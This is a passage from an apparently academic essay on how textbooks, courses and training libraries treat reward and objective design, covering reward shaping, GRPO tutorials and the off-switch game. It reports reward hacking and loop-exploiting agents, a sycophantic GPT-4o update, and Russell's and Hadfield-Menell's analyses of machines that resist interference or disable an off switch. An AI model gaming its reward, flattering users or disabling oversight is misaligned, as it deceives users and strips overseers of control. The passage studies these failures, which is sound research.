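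The textbook then explains that designers usually try a reward, watch the agent, and adjust the reward if the agent learns too slowly or learns the wrong thing. It suggests that a designer can instead leave the reward alone and start the agent with better value estimates, or begin with an easier version of the task and gradually make it harder. If an expert can demonstrate the task, the agent can imitate the expert or try to infer a reward from the demonstrations. Inference can't recover the expert's reward exactly, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is the same for every state and action fits any behaviour.

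A computer can also search for a reward by training an agent on each candidate and scoring the result with a "high-level" objective that encodes the designer's true goal. In such experiments, an agent with limited time or information sometimes got closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. The section compares this to taste. Animals can't measure the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved to like certain flavours. But someone still has to write the high-level objective, and the section doesn't explain how. Its three pages cover several ways to turn a goal into a useful training signal, but give much less guidance on choosing the goal.

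Five pages later, in the book's closing discussion of safety, the authors warn about specification gaming but add that an agent's unexpected ways of collecting reward are sometimes clever solutions.

### Bonuses in the book's own examples

Some of the book's examples depart from the advice on page 54. Dyna-Q is an agent that learns a model of its environment and practises on simulated experience from that model. In one experiment, the agent learns a route around a barrier in a maze, and after 3,000 steps a shorter route opens on the other side. Ordinary Dyna-Q never finds it, because its model contains no shortcut and more practice only confirms the old route. The authors' improved version, Dyna-Q+, does find it. If the agent hasn't tried an action for τ steps, the simulated reward becomes

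r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. With κ = 0.01, an action the agent hasn't tried for 10,000 steps earns a bonus of 1, as much as reaching the goal.

The bonus rewards exploration, which is a means of reaching the goal. The book adds it only during simulated practice and judges both agents by the real reward. But the bonus changes the agent's estimates of how good each action is, and the book acknowledges that constant testing has a downside. In Exercise 8.4, students examine whether the bonus needs to affect those estimates at all by moving it into the rule for choosing actions and running an experiment to compare the two designs. This is a rare exercise about where to put an incentive, though the book presents it as a question about exploration.

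A case study of gliding shows why designers reward means as well as ends. Reddy and colleagues wanted a simulated glider to gain height in rising air. They first rewarded it at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, with a large penalty for touching the ground. This reward closely matched the goal, but the glider failed to learn from it in flights of realistic length. A flight lasted 150 steps, and at the study's discount factor of 0.98, a reward 150 steps away counts for about 5% of its value. After trying various reward signals, the researchers found that rewarding a combination of vertical wind speed and vertical wind acceleration at every step worked best, and the glider learned to spiral upwards.

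Mathewson cites a similar result from OpenAI's program for the video game Dota. Training was about ten times slower with rewards only for winning and losing than with a hand-weighted mixture of signals from the game. The advice to reward only the end result can therefore make training much slower, and experts often don't follow it when they write rewards themselves.

### Which goals a reward can express

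Sutton and Barto present the reward hypothesis as an informal idea that has worked well in practice. Later researchers have worked out when it is true. Abel and colleagues consider a designer who wants an agent to do a task. The designer might describe the task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths the agent could take, but can give the agent only a Markov reward, which depends on the current step and not on the earlier history. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each kind of description, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

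In a small example, Bob moves back and forth between two rooms and decides in each whether to leave the light on or off. Alice is equally happy with any policy that leaves at least one light on. For Bob's return to match her preferences, turning off either light alone must leave the return unchanged. But the return is the sum of what he earns in the two rooms, so turning off both lights also leaves it unchanged, and the one policy Alice rejects gets the same return as the ones she accepts.

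Alice can get around this by letting the acceptable policies have different returns, with a small penalty for each light that is off, so that having both lights off scores worst. She can also include the position of the other light in the state. Abel and colleagues give efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward for a finite environment or determine that none exists. The algorithms take Alice's description of the task as input, so she still has to decide what she finds acceptable.

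Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give exact conditions. They start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. Four of their five conditions are the classic ones for representing preferences by expected utility:

- **Completeness:** the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
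- **Transitivity:** preferences don't run in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third outcome into two options, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These conditions already guarantee a reward of a kind. It is the change in utility at each step, but calculating it may require a memory of everything that has happened so far. To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition about time. With it, the utility u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is

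u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Putting the same first step before two futures can shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse their order. A person who likes variety breaks this condition, because he prefers meat for dinner after fish for lunch, and fish after meat. A reward that depends only on the current meal can't express his taste, but one that also depends on the previous meal can. The preferences determine the discount factor γ, which may vary from step to step, so a designer who accepts the conditions can't pick γ for convenience without changing the goal.

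Real goals can violate the other conditions too. A designer who would not accept even a tiny risk of a death in exchange for faster deliveries violates continuity. Someone who finds justice and mercy impossible to compare violates completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the reward hypothesis as a dogma partly for this reason and recommends staying open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

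Murphy brings some of this into the teaching literature. In the section on reward functions in his first chapter, he says that the truth of the reward hypothesis depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". This comes much earlier than page 469, and it gives students a reason to doubt that every goal can be expressed as a reward.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy alone

Extra rewards that speed up learning are called reward shaping, and a careless one can ruin the task. Suppose an agent is standing next to the finish and γ is 0.9. Finishing now pays 4 and ends the episode. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 1 whenever the agent steps towards the finish from one square further back. The agent can now step away, step back for the bonus, and repeat. It earns 1 on every second step, which is worth

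0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.9 / 0.19 ≈ 4.7

This is more than 4, so the best policy is to go back and forth forever.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced known failures of this sort to the form of the bonus and showed which form is safe. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number for how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

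F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves away. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The starting state's potential is subtracted from the return of every policy that starts there, so the best policy stays the best. This requires the final term to vanish, which discounting ensures in an endless run if the potentials are bounded, but a run that ends must have a final state with a potential of 0.

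In the example, suppose the square next to the finish has a potential of 1, and the finish and the square further back each have a potential of 0. Stepping from the further square to the nearer one now earns 0.9, but stepping away again loses 1.

| What the agent does | Original reward | Bonus of 1 for stepping back | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes now | **4** | 4 | **3** |
| Steps away, returns, then finishes | 3.24 | 4.14 | 2.24 |
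| Steps away and back forever | 0 | **4.74** | −1 |

Every figure in the last column is exactly 1 below the original, so finishing now is best again.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than adding a potential-based bonus or rescaling the rewards can make a worse policy come out best unless the designer knows more about the environment. The guarantee covers only the best policy for the original reward, so if that reward was a poor statement of the goal, a potential-based bonus will help the agent learn the wrong behavior faster.

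The theorem also connects with Sutton and Barto's advice to put prior knowledge into the agent's initial value estimates. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent whose initial estimates come from Φ makes the same updates as one that receives the potential-based bonus. Sutton and Barto mention this only in an endnote on page 480. In the main text, they warn that well-meant extra rewards can lead an agent astray, but they leave out the simple formula for identifying rewards that won't.

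### What courses add

Some other teaching material covers reward design at greater length, but none of the four examples here shows graded work on it. The sample is small, and lecturers may set assignments that don't appear in their slides.

O'Reilly's *Rewards*, chapter 16 of the textbook *Foundations of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is short and entirely about reward design. It covers the scale and frequency of rewards and how an agent might exploit them, and ends with guidelines. It calls reward design one of the fundamental problems of the field, but still defines a reward as a number "from an environment".

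Hahsler's *Reward Engineering*, a lecture for a course at Southern Methodist University, draws on section 17.4 and other sources. It covers the shaping formula, rewards for curiosity and the inference of rewards from experts. Hahsler uses a maze called Frozen Lake as the example and suggests the negative distance to the goal as the potential. He says that this doesn't change the best policy, but omits the condition that final states must have a potential of 0. Falling through a hole in Frozen Lake also ends the episode, so the designer would have to set the potential of a hole to 0 separately, because its distance from the goal would otherwise make it negative.

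The lecture also describes one-time "milestone" rewards as a simplified version of potential-based shaping. They prevent endless loops but lack its guarantee. The middle row of the table shows why, since a single bonus of 1 makes the detour worth 4.14 and finishing worth only 4. Hahsler warns that milestones can mislead an agent. The closing list of what students should know includes explaining how rewards express a goal, understanding the techniques and recognising when a reward has gone wrong, but not designing a reward.

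Knox's lecture comes closest to the "designed" row of the scale. It defines an aligned reward function as one that ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, as the people affected would rank them. Students then have to choose the rewards for a grid task, without discounting, where the purpose is to reach a goal square in the shortest average time from any starting square.

The answer is −1 per step, because the return is then the negative of the time taken. A reward of 1 for each move towards the goal and 0 for other moves would make the agent step back and forth forever. Giving 0 for moves towards the goal and −1 for other moves produces the right behaviour on this grid, but it penalises wrong moves instead of time, and it fails if someone moves the goal or the designer is mistaken about which moves lead there.

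The exercise makes students test a reward by asking what its total means, which is more than most textbook problems do. But its purpose is so precise that there is essentially one good answer, so students don't have to weigh one aim against another. Knox also tells them that there are no best practices yet for designing aligned rewards, but sketches some and offers checks for finding flawed rewards. A lecturer could reasonably hesitate to grade a skill that has no agreed method, although lecturers do grade essays and software designs, which have no agreed method either.

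An undergraduate course may leave out reward design. *Bridging the Gap Between Theoretical and Practical Reinforcement Learning in Undergraduate Education* (Atif and Shaikh, 2025) describes a course at Habib University in Karachi whose lectures draw on chapters 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 13 of Sutton and Barto. Those chapters include the chess example but not section 17.4. One of the course's four learning outcomes is to model well-known problems in the reinforcement-learning framework, which could include choosing a reward. Another is to analyse algorithms for problems "given in the standard RL framework".

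Between 2023 and 2025, the university added practical labs, and the average grade, based on quizzes, assignments and a project, rose from about 81% to 88%. The ten lab topics range from an introduction to the software to advanced algorithms, but don't include reward design. The labs use Gymnasium, a software library whose environments have predefined rewards. In some labs, students' trained agents compete in a tournament.

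## Who supplies the objective in exercises, competitions and software

Predefined rewards like those in the Habib University labs let students start training an agent at once and let their agents compete in the same tournament. But in these labs, as in much of the practice that learners get, a teacher, a competition host or a software library's developer has chosen the objective for them. Tutorials on training language models by reinforcement learning are an exception, because learners often have to write the reward as code, though they may get little help checking it.

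### Fixed targets and leaderboards

Many programming assignments have an automatic grader. The student uploads a model, a script runs it on hidden test data, and the student passes if the accuracy reaches, say, 90%. A lecturer can mark 300 students' work overnight, all to the same standard. Accuracy is a good test of whether students can program a decision tree, since a broken tree will usually score badly.

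The weakness appears when the task has its own purpose. Suppose the assignment is to screen 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and missing an ill patient does ten times as much harm as a false alarm.

| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 91% | 630 |
| Model B | 10 | 110 | 88% | 210 |

The student with model A passes and the one with model B fails, although model B does a third as much harm. A student who noticed this could explain it well in writing, but the grading script would give no marks for the explanation.

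On competition websites such as Kaggle, the host publishes data and a metric, and a leaderboard ranks entries by how they score on that metric against answers the entrants can't see. In Kaggle's Titanic competition for beginners, entrants predict which passengers survived the sinking, and their score is the percentage of passengers they classify correctly. Teachers can also set up competitions for their own classes.

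A fixed metric makes the comparison fair, since entrants who could choose their own would choose one that favored their models. Kaggle also ranks the final entries on a separate part of the hidden data, to guard against people who tune their models to the quirks of the data behind the leaderboard. Both rankings use the same metric, so this check can't show that the metric measures the wrong thing.

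The host may have chosen the metric with care, but entrants never have to ask who would use their predictions. Kaggle's beginners' competition on house prices compares the logarithms of the predicted and actual prices, so that the same percentage error counts equally on cheap and expensive houses. Predicting $110,000 for a $100,000 house is as bad as predicting $550,000 for a $500,000 house, since both are 10% too high. If the metric used squared errors in dollars, the second mistake would count 25 times as much. Logarithms would suit a website that wants every homeowner to trust its estimates. A bank that lends against the houses might prefer squared dollar errors, because its losses are in dollars.

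They do learn to match the training loss to the metric, which is one useful part of specification. An entrant who trains on raw prices with squared error is optimising the wrong quantity, and can fix this by taking the logarithm of the prices first.

### A similarity measure nobody had given

Students can also supply part of an objective without noticing. *Data Vision* (Passi and Jackson, 2017) describes a graduate machine learning class of about 80 students at a large university on the US East Coast. One of the researchers enrolled in autumn 2014 and observed the class for four months.

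One lesson introduced clustering, which means sorting data into groups of similar items. The instructor showed a picture of dots and asked how many clusters the students saw. Most said three. He then showed that the dots could also form two clusters, or a different three, and pointed out that he hadn't told them what made two dots similar. "But, you all somehow assumed Euclidean Distance," he said, meaning ordinary straight-line distance.

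A similarity measure acts much like an objective in clustering, because it determines what counts as a good group. For example, a bank might group three customers by age and income. Ann is 30 and earns $40,000, Bob is 60 and earns $40,100, and Cath is 31 and earns $42,000. If the bank records income in dollars, the straight-line distance from Ann is about 104 to Bob and 2,000 to Cath, so Ann belongs with Bob. If it records income in thousands of dollars, the same formula gives distances of about 30 and 2.2, so Ann belongs with Cath.

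The instructor's question could have led to such a discussion, but he soon answered it himself. He told the class that closer points are similar, and that he hadn't defined similarity exactly but it was intuitive. He then demonstrated an algorithm on eight dots. Each dot starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm keeps merging similar clusters until only one is left, measuring the similarity of two clusters by their closest members. The dots had no labels and the graph had no name, and Passi and Jackson report that nobody told the students what the dots represented and that the students never asked.

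The two researchers also observed three workshops on analysing literature by computer, each with 9 to 13 participants, where nobody had prepared the problem beforehand. The participants chose Gothic novels because digital copies seemed easy to get, although only one of them had a research interest in the genre. They wanted a program to extract everything the characters say, so they needed a proxy for speech, and chose text between quotation marks. The first novel they tried contained no quotation marks, except one produced by a scanning error. Some novels marked speech with dashes, but dashes also marked unfinished sentences, so the group kept to quotation marks for simplicity.

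The program then cut almost half the novels into an odd number of sections, which some participants took for a mistake. One of them eventually worked out that an even number of quotation marks always cuts a text into an odd number of pieces, so the even results were the suspicious ones. The group ended the session without a reliable program, but they had practised deciding what to look for and what a correct result would be, which the class with the dots didn't need to do.

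Passi and Jackson conclude that data analysis is "rule-based" but not "rule-bound". As in chess, the rules limit which moves are allowed but don't determine which one to choose, so students need to learn discretion as well as technique. They also see value in the abstract lesson, which lets students manipulate any data they can represent as dots. Their evidence comes from one class and one series of workshops at one university, so it can't establish how common such lessons are.

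### Defaults in software libraries

Scikit-learn is a popular Python library for machine learning, and Keras is a library for neural networks. The table lists some choices that they and Gymnasium make for the user or leave open.

| What the user calls | What happens by default |
|---|---|
| `score` on a scikit-learn classifier | Returns the share of correct predictions |
| `score` on a scikit-learn regression model | Returns R², which compares the model's squared error with that of always predicting the mean |
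| `predict` on a two-class logistic regression in scikit-learn | Picks the more probable class, which means a threshold of 0.5 |
| `compile` in Keras | Sets no loss, so the user normally has to name one before training |
| `step` in Gymnasium | Returns the reward that the environment's author wrote |

The scikit-learn defaults can build on one another. Grid search tries many settings and keeps those with the best `score`, so a user who never specifies a metric gets the classifier that made the fewest mistakes. `predict` then applies the threshold of 0.5, which is far too high for the earlier medical example, where a miss was ten times as bad as a false alarm.

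Users can change all of this. Since version 1.5, scikit-learn has included a tool that chooses the threshold to maximise a metric, and the documentation has a worked example with unequal costs for misclassifying good and bad credit risks. But the tool also has a default metric, balanced accuracy, which averages the share of ill patients and the share of healthy patients that the model classifies correctly. With 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones, a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, regardless of the illness.

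Keras and PyTorch, another neural network library, make the choice of loss more visible because the user has to type its name, but a beginner will probably copy the name from a tutorial. PyTorch's quick-start tutorial trains a network on pictures of clothes with cross-entropy and reports its accuracy, and TensorFlow's tutorial for Keras beginners does the same with handwritten digits. Cross-entropy and accuracy are sensible choices for these tasks. A learner who moves on to medical scans can reuse the code, and it will still run even if those choices don't suit the new task.

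Gymnasium returns the reward alongside the agent's next observation, and the formula behind it is in the source code. walkinglabs' *Reward Functions*, a section of an online textbook, sets out several of these formulas. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, gets

reward = forward speed − 0.1 × (sum of squared actions)

where the second term discourages violent movements. Ant, a robot with four legs, also gets 1 for every step it stays upright and healthy, and pays 0.5 times the sum of squared actions plus a small charge for collisions. An ant that stands still therefore earns about 1 per step. If it walks at a speed of 1 and its movements cost 1.5, it earns only 0.5, so a clumsy first attempt at walking can be worse than standing still.

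Researchers who compare learning algorithms on Ant need this formula to stay fixed, for the same reason that Kaggle entrants need a fixed metric. A student can still learn a lot by changing it. In walkinglabs' simplest example, an agent gets 1 for reaching a goal on a grid and 0, −0.01 or +0.02 for each step, depending on the version. The textbook warns that with +0.02 per step, the agent may wander near the goal forever, like the earlier agent that kept stepping back for a bonus. Endless wandering is worth 0.02/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ is 0.99 and 0.2 when γ is 0.9.

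### Tutorials in which learners write the reward

Someone who wants to improve a language model by reinforcement learning has to supply a reward function, which takes the model's text and returns a number. Many current tutorials use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt, often 4 to 16, and the reward function scores them. Training then makes the answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

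Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, teaches GRPO in a free course that uses its own software library, TRL. Learners first read *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning and its Role in LLMs*, which gives the traditional account of reward as feedback from the environment. Later they write the reward function themselves. *Implementing GRPO in TRL* calls this function crucial and gives code for several examples. One gives a higher reward for longer text, with no upper limit. Another gives 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem. A third gives 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer between the right markers, and 0.5 if the markers are there but contain very little.

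In the course's *Practical Exercise* by mlabonne, the aim is to get a small model to write text that is 50 tokens long. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The reward is

−|50 − len(completion)|

But `len` counts the characters in the text, so the reward is highest at 50 characters, or roughly ten words. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation illustrates the difference between tokens and characters with the phrase "in the sky.", which is 4 tokens or 12 characters, including the space before it.

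Learners then watch the reward rise towards 0, which mlabonne calls a good sign that the model is learning the correct length. The reward measures only length in characters, so fifty full stops would score as well as a good 50-character summary. At the end, learners give the model a passage about cats and print its output. The exercise includes no step for judging the output and doesn't mention reward hacking. Still, the training takes only about an hour on one graphics processor, and a toy reward is enough to show how the software works.

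Even experts make mistakes in reward functions this short. In the forum thread *Help understanding GRPO quick start in docs*, a learner asked about an official example whose comment described a reward for text close to 20 characters. The formula was |20 − length|, without the minus sign it needed in front. A text of exactly 20 characters therefore earned 0, the lowest possible reward, while one of 256 characters earned 236.

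Another learner ran the same example with the minus sign in place and described the result in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*. The model soon answered every prompt with random numbers, up to its limit of 256 tokens. All eight answers in a group then had the same length and the same reward, so none was better than average and the model stopped improving. The post concludes that designing a reward takes a lot of debugging.

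But "reward hacking" seems to be the wrong name for this. A model that games its objective scores well on it, whereas 256 characters of random numbers would score −236, a terrible result. The failure was in the training, and someone who mistakes it for a loophole may waste time rewriting a reward that already penalises the bad behaviour. (Oddly, the version without the minus sign would have rewarded exactly this behaviour, although the code in the post includes the sign.)

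The current documentation contains another mistake. One example in *GRPO Trainer* trains a model on maths and coding problems, with a separate reward function for each. The dataset labels the coding problems "code", but the coding reward function checks for "coding", so these problems receive neither reward.

In the quick start of the same documentation, learners no longer write a reward but import a ready-made one that checks answers to maths problems. This is a much better objective than text length, but it puts the exercise back in the "supplied" row of the scale. By contrast, the developers of Oumi, another training library, label their length-based rewards as toys and expect most users to write their own.

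### What learners hear about reward hacking

Hugging Face's course says little about the subject. Its *Understanding the DeepSeek R1 Paper* has one bullet point about poorly designed rewards. In *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, Yamani warns that the model might learn reward hacking if the KL penalty, which discourages drifting away from the original model, is too weak. Hugging Face turns this penalty off by default in TRL, citing several studies that found it inessential for training, so a learner who wants it as a safeguard has to know to turn it on.

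The short course *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning LLMs With GRPO*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI and the AI company Predibase, spends more time on rewards. Learners develop a reward for a model that plays the word game Wordle. The lesson list in *Quick Guide & Tips* shows about 80 minutes of video, including ten on reward functions, twelve on using a language model as a judge and seven on reward hacking. The course teaches learners to overcome reward hacking by adding penalties, but a penalty can stop a trick only after the designer has noticed it.

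*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers training in which the reward comes from a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's accompanying course deals mainly with what happens when training optimises such a reward too far. It distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation, which beginners easily confuse. An overfitted model does well on its training data but badly on new data, by the same measure. If a model is over-optimised, it does well by that measure even on new data, but the measure no longer tracks what users want. Kaggle's second set of hidden data protects only against overfitting.

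The lecture illustrates this with an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They used a large reward model in place of people's true preferences, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell.

Lambert also describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model agree with almost anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days after releasing it. The reward had included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well on benchmarks and test users preferred it, but OpenAI had no test for flattery before release, and it went ahead even though expert testers said the model "felt off". Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to improve.

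walkinglabs' *Extended Practice* has learners deliberately create a bad reward in a controlled experiment. It advises designers to fix the reward when a model hacks it, because the model is only optimising an objective that they wrote incorrectly.

### How group normalisation changes the weight of a reward

Adding a second reward, such as a bonus for good formatting, can have effects that are hard to predict from the code. GRPO doesn't use the rewards directly. It first converts each one into an advantage:

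advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Hugging Face compares this to grading on a curve.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns another 0.5. The model writes four answers to a hard problem. All are wrong, but two are in the right format, so the rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and every reward is 0.25 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.25. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

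On an easier problem, two of the four answers are correct and none is in the right format. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1, so two neatly formatted wrong answers get the same push as two correct ones. (Yamani's code divides by a slightly larger standard deviation, which gives 0.87 in place of 1 in both cases.)

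| Group of four answers | Rewards | Advantages | Rewards minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong, two in the right format | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| Two correct, none in the right format | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| All correct, two in the right format | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +0.25, +0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| One correct, one wrong in the right format, two with neither | 1, 0.5, 0, 0 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 | +0.63, +0.13, −0.38, −0.38 |

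In the first row, format matters as much as correctness, although someone who sets the format reward to 0.5 probably expects it to matter half as much. Cutting the format reward to 0.01 would change nothing there, because dividing by the standard deviation scales it back up. In the third row, training discourages two correct answers because of their formatting. The size of the format reward matters only when correctness also varies within the group. In the last row, cutting the format reward to 0.01 lowers the second answer's advantage from +0.30 to −0.56.

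A new reward term therefore has the most influence where the other terms don't distinguish between answers, such as on problems that the model always gets wrong or always gets right. The average reward can rise without the model solving more problems. The same is true of a penalty meant to stop reward hacking. Designers can check for this before training by writing down a few likely groups of answers and calculating the advantages by hand.

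Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found the same loss of information in groups of two answers, where each answer could earn two rewards worth 1 each. Total rewards of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The researchers argue that an answer that meets both requirements should be reinforced more strongly than one that meets only one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also points out that, with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation preserves only which reward is higher.

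One possible remedy is to skip the division, which TRL allows. The formatted wrong answers then get half the push of the correct ones, as the last column of the table shows. But *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that two answers with the same total still get the same advantage, however they earned that total. And when Liu and colleagues taught a model to use software tools, the version trained without the division got better at making correct calls but failed to learn the format.

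Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and then applies the weights. In the first row of the table, format would have advantages of +1 and −1, and a weight of 0.5 would halve them. In the second row, correctness would keep its full +1 and −1. GDPO did better than GRPO on tool use, maths and programming, with up to 6.3% higher accuracy on a set of competition maths problems.

Weights alone still didn't always work. When one objective was much easier than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one whatever its weight, much as Lambert guessed. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the easy reward only to answers that also met the hard requirement. In the first row of the table, all four answers would then get a reward of 0, so the model wouldn't be trained to format wrong answers, but it also wouldn't learn anything else from that group. If the program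 that checks the answers relies on the format to find them, a model that has never learned the format may never get credit for a correct answer. A designer may therefore need to reward format by itself at first.

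## Textbooks that treat the objective as a choice

Most of the books and courses discussed so far supply the objective or give little help in choosing it, but some textbooks treat the choice as a problem to solve. They warn students that a stated objective can be wrong, or give a method for choosing one, such as a way to turn someone's preferences into numbers. A student who gets only the warning may still not know how to choose an objective.

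### Russell and Norvig in 2009 and 2020

The change is clearest in Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence*, the best-selling textbook in the field. It is used at over 1,300 universities in 118 countries, according to the author's note in Russell's *Human Compatible*.

The third edition (2009) defined the goal of AI as building systems that maximise expected utility, with the designers supplying the utility function. Chapter 2 did warn against rewarding the wrong thing, using the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up. The robot can score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again, so the designer should reward a clean floor instead. The larger warning came in chapter 26 of 27, on philosophy, where the authors wrote that specifying the right utility function "is not so easy". Their example is a system told to minimise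 human suffering. Because people find ways to suffer even in paradise, the best policy by that measure is to end the human race. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 forum post, quoted the passage and welcomed it as mainstream coverage.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) moves this concern to the preface and introduction. The preface no longer assumes that the system has a fixed, known objective. The system may be uncertain what people want, and must learn what to maximise while still behaving sensibly. The introduction explains why, using the example of a self-driving car. Reaching the destination safely is not a complete objective, because every journey carries some risk and a car designed only for safety would stay in the garage. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept for a faster trip, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how gently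 it should brake.

Norvig has made a similar complaint about the whole field in a short talk, *Utility in AI*. He says researchers have spent decades on the "expected" and "maximising" parts of maximising expected utility, but have taken the utility "as a given".

### The argument against the standard model

Russell calls the usual approach, in which people define the objective and the machine pursues it, the standard model. This model covers both a route planner with a cost function and a reinforcement-learning agent with a reward. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he concludes that the standard model is a mistake despite its achievements.

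Russell starts from the claim that people can rarely write down their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as board games. A weak system with a bad objective does limited damage, and in a laboratory its developers can reset it and try again. A more capable system will pursue the bad objective more effectively, and may act in advance to stop anyone from interfering. It therefore makes no sense for people to deploy machines with fixed objectives that may well differ from their own. He wants machines to pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, and to treat what people do, say and choose as evidence.

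Russell accepts the standard reason for ignoring this kind of uncertainty, but only when a machine can never learn more about what people want. Such a machine can replace its range of possible objectives with their average and behave exactly as before. This no longer works if the machine can get more evidence, because it might do better by waiting for it. For example, a doctor's software that can ask a patient about side effects shouldn't act on the preferences of the average patient.

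Human behaviour can be poor evidence, though. Russell points out that a machine watching someone lose at chess might conclude that the player wanted to lose, unless it allows for mistakes. Doctors' decisions did little to correct the health-care algorithm described earlier, so a system that learned the meaning of "need" from those decisions would probably have repeated much of the original error.

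A designer who makes the machine uncertain about its objective must still decide which objectives it should treat as possible, how likely each one is, how behaviour relates to preferences, and whose preferences count. These decisions differ from writing one reward function, and they aren't obviously easier.

### The off-switch calculation

The fourth edition's main mathematical argument for uncertainty comes from *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016). The textbook presents it as a story about a robot, Robbie, considering whether to book an expensive hotel room for a busy woman, Harriet. Robbie wants only what is best for her but doesn't know how much she would value the room.

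Suppose Robbie believes that the booking's value to Harriet is equally likely to be anything between −40 and +60. It has three options.

- **Book at once.** The average value is halfway between −40 and +60, which is 10.
- **Switch itself off.** The value is 0.
- **Propose the booking and let Harriet veto it.** There is a 60% chance that the value is positive. It then averages 30, and Harriet lets the booking go ahead. Otherwise she switches Robbie off and the value is 0. The average is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

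Letting Harriet decide is worth 8 more than booking at once, because she prevents the bookings that would do harm. Those are the 40% of cases with a negative value, which average −20, so preventing them adds 0.4 × 20 = 8.

The result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If p(u) is the probability density that Robbie assigns to the value u, then

value of booking at once = ∫ u p(u) du over all u

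value of deferring = ∫ u p(u) du over positive u only

The second integral leaves out the negative part, so it can't be smaller than the first. It can't be below 0 either, so Robbie has no reason to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Harriet's veto is information about whether the booking is good for her.

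The calculation assumes that Harriet knows what the booking is worth to her and vetoes it exactly when that value is negative. It also assumes that asking her does not reduce her utility, since booking at once would be better if the interruption reduced it by more than 8. Robbie must care only about her utility, and the range of values it considers possible must include the true one. Her response must also be the only available evidence of her preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if Robbie could learn about them in another way, it might do better to disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

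The assumption that Harriet judges correctly matters most. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, regardless of what is at stake. Deferring is then worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

which is more than 10 only if e is below about 0.31. The table shows how her errors and Robbie's beliefs combine.

| Robbie's belief about the booking's value | Book at once | Defer, Harriet never errs | Defer, she errs 20% of the time | Defer, she errs 40% of the time |
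|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from −40 to +60 | 10 | **18** | **12.8** | 7.6 |
| Anywhere from 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |

In this game, a machine gains from leaving its off switch working only if it believes that the action it prefers might be harmful and trusts the human to notice. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, as the middle row shows. Robbie doesn't know the exact value of the booking but is sure that it is good, so a veto could only be a mistake. The introduction to Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* is therefore too broad in treating uncertainty about what people want as both necessary and sufficient for this gain.

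Errors at a constant rate are a harsh assumption, because people tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by giving Harriet a probability of

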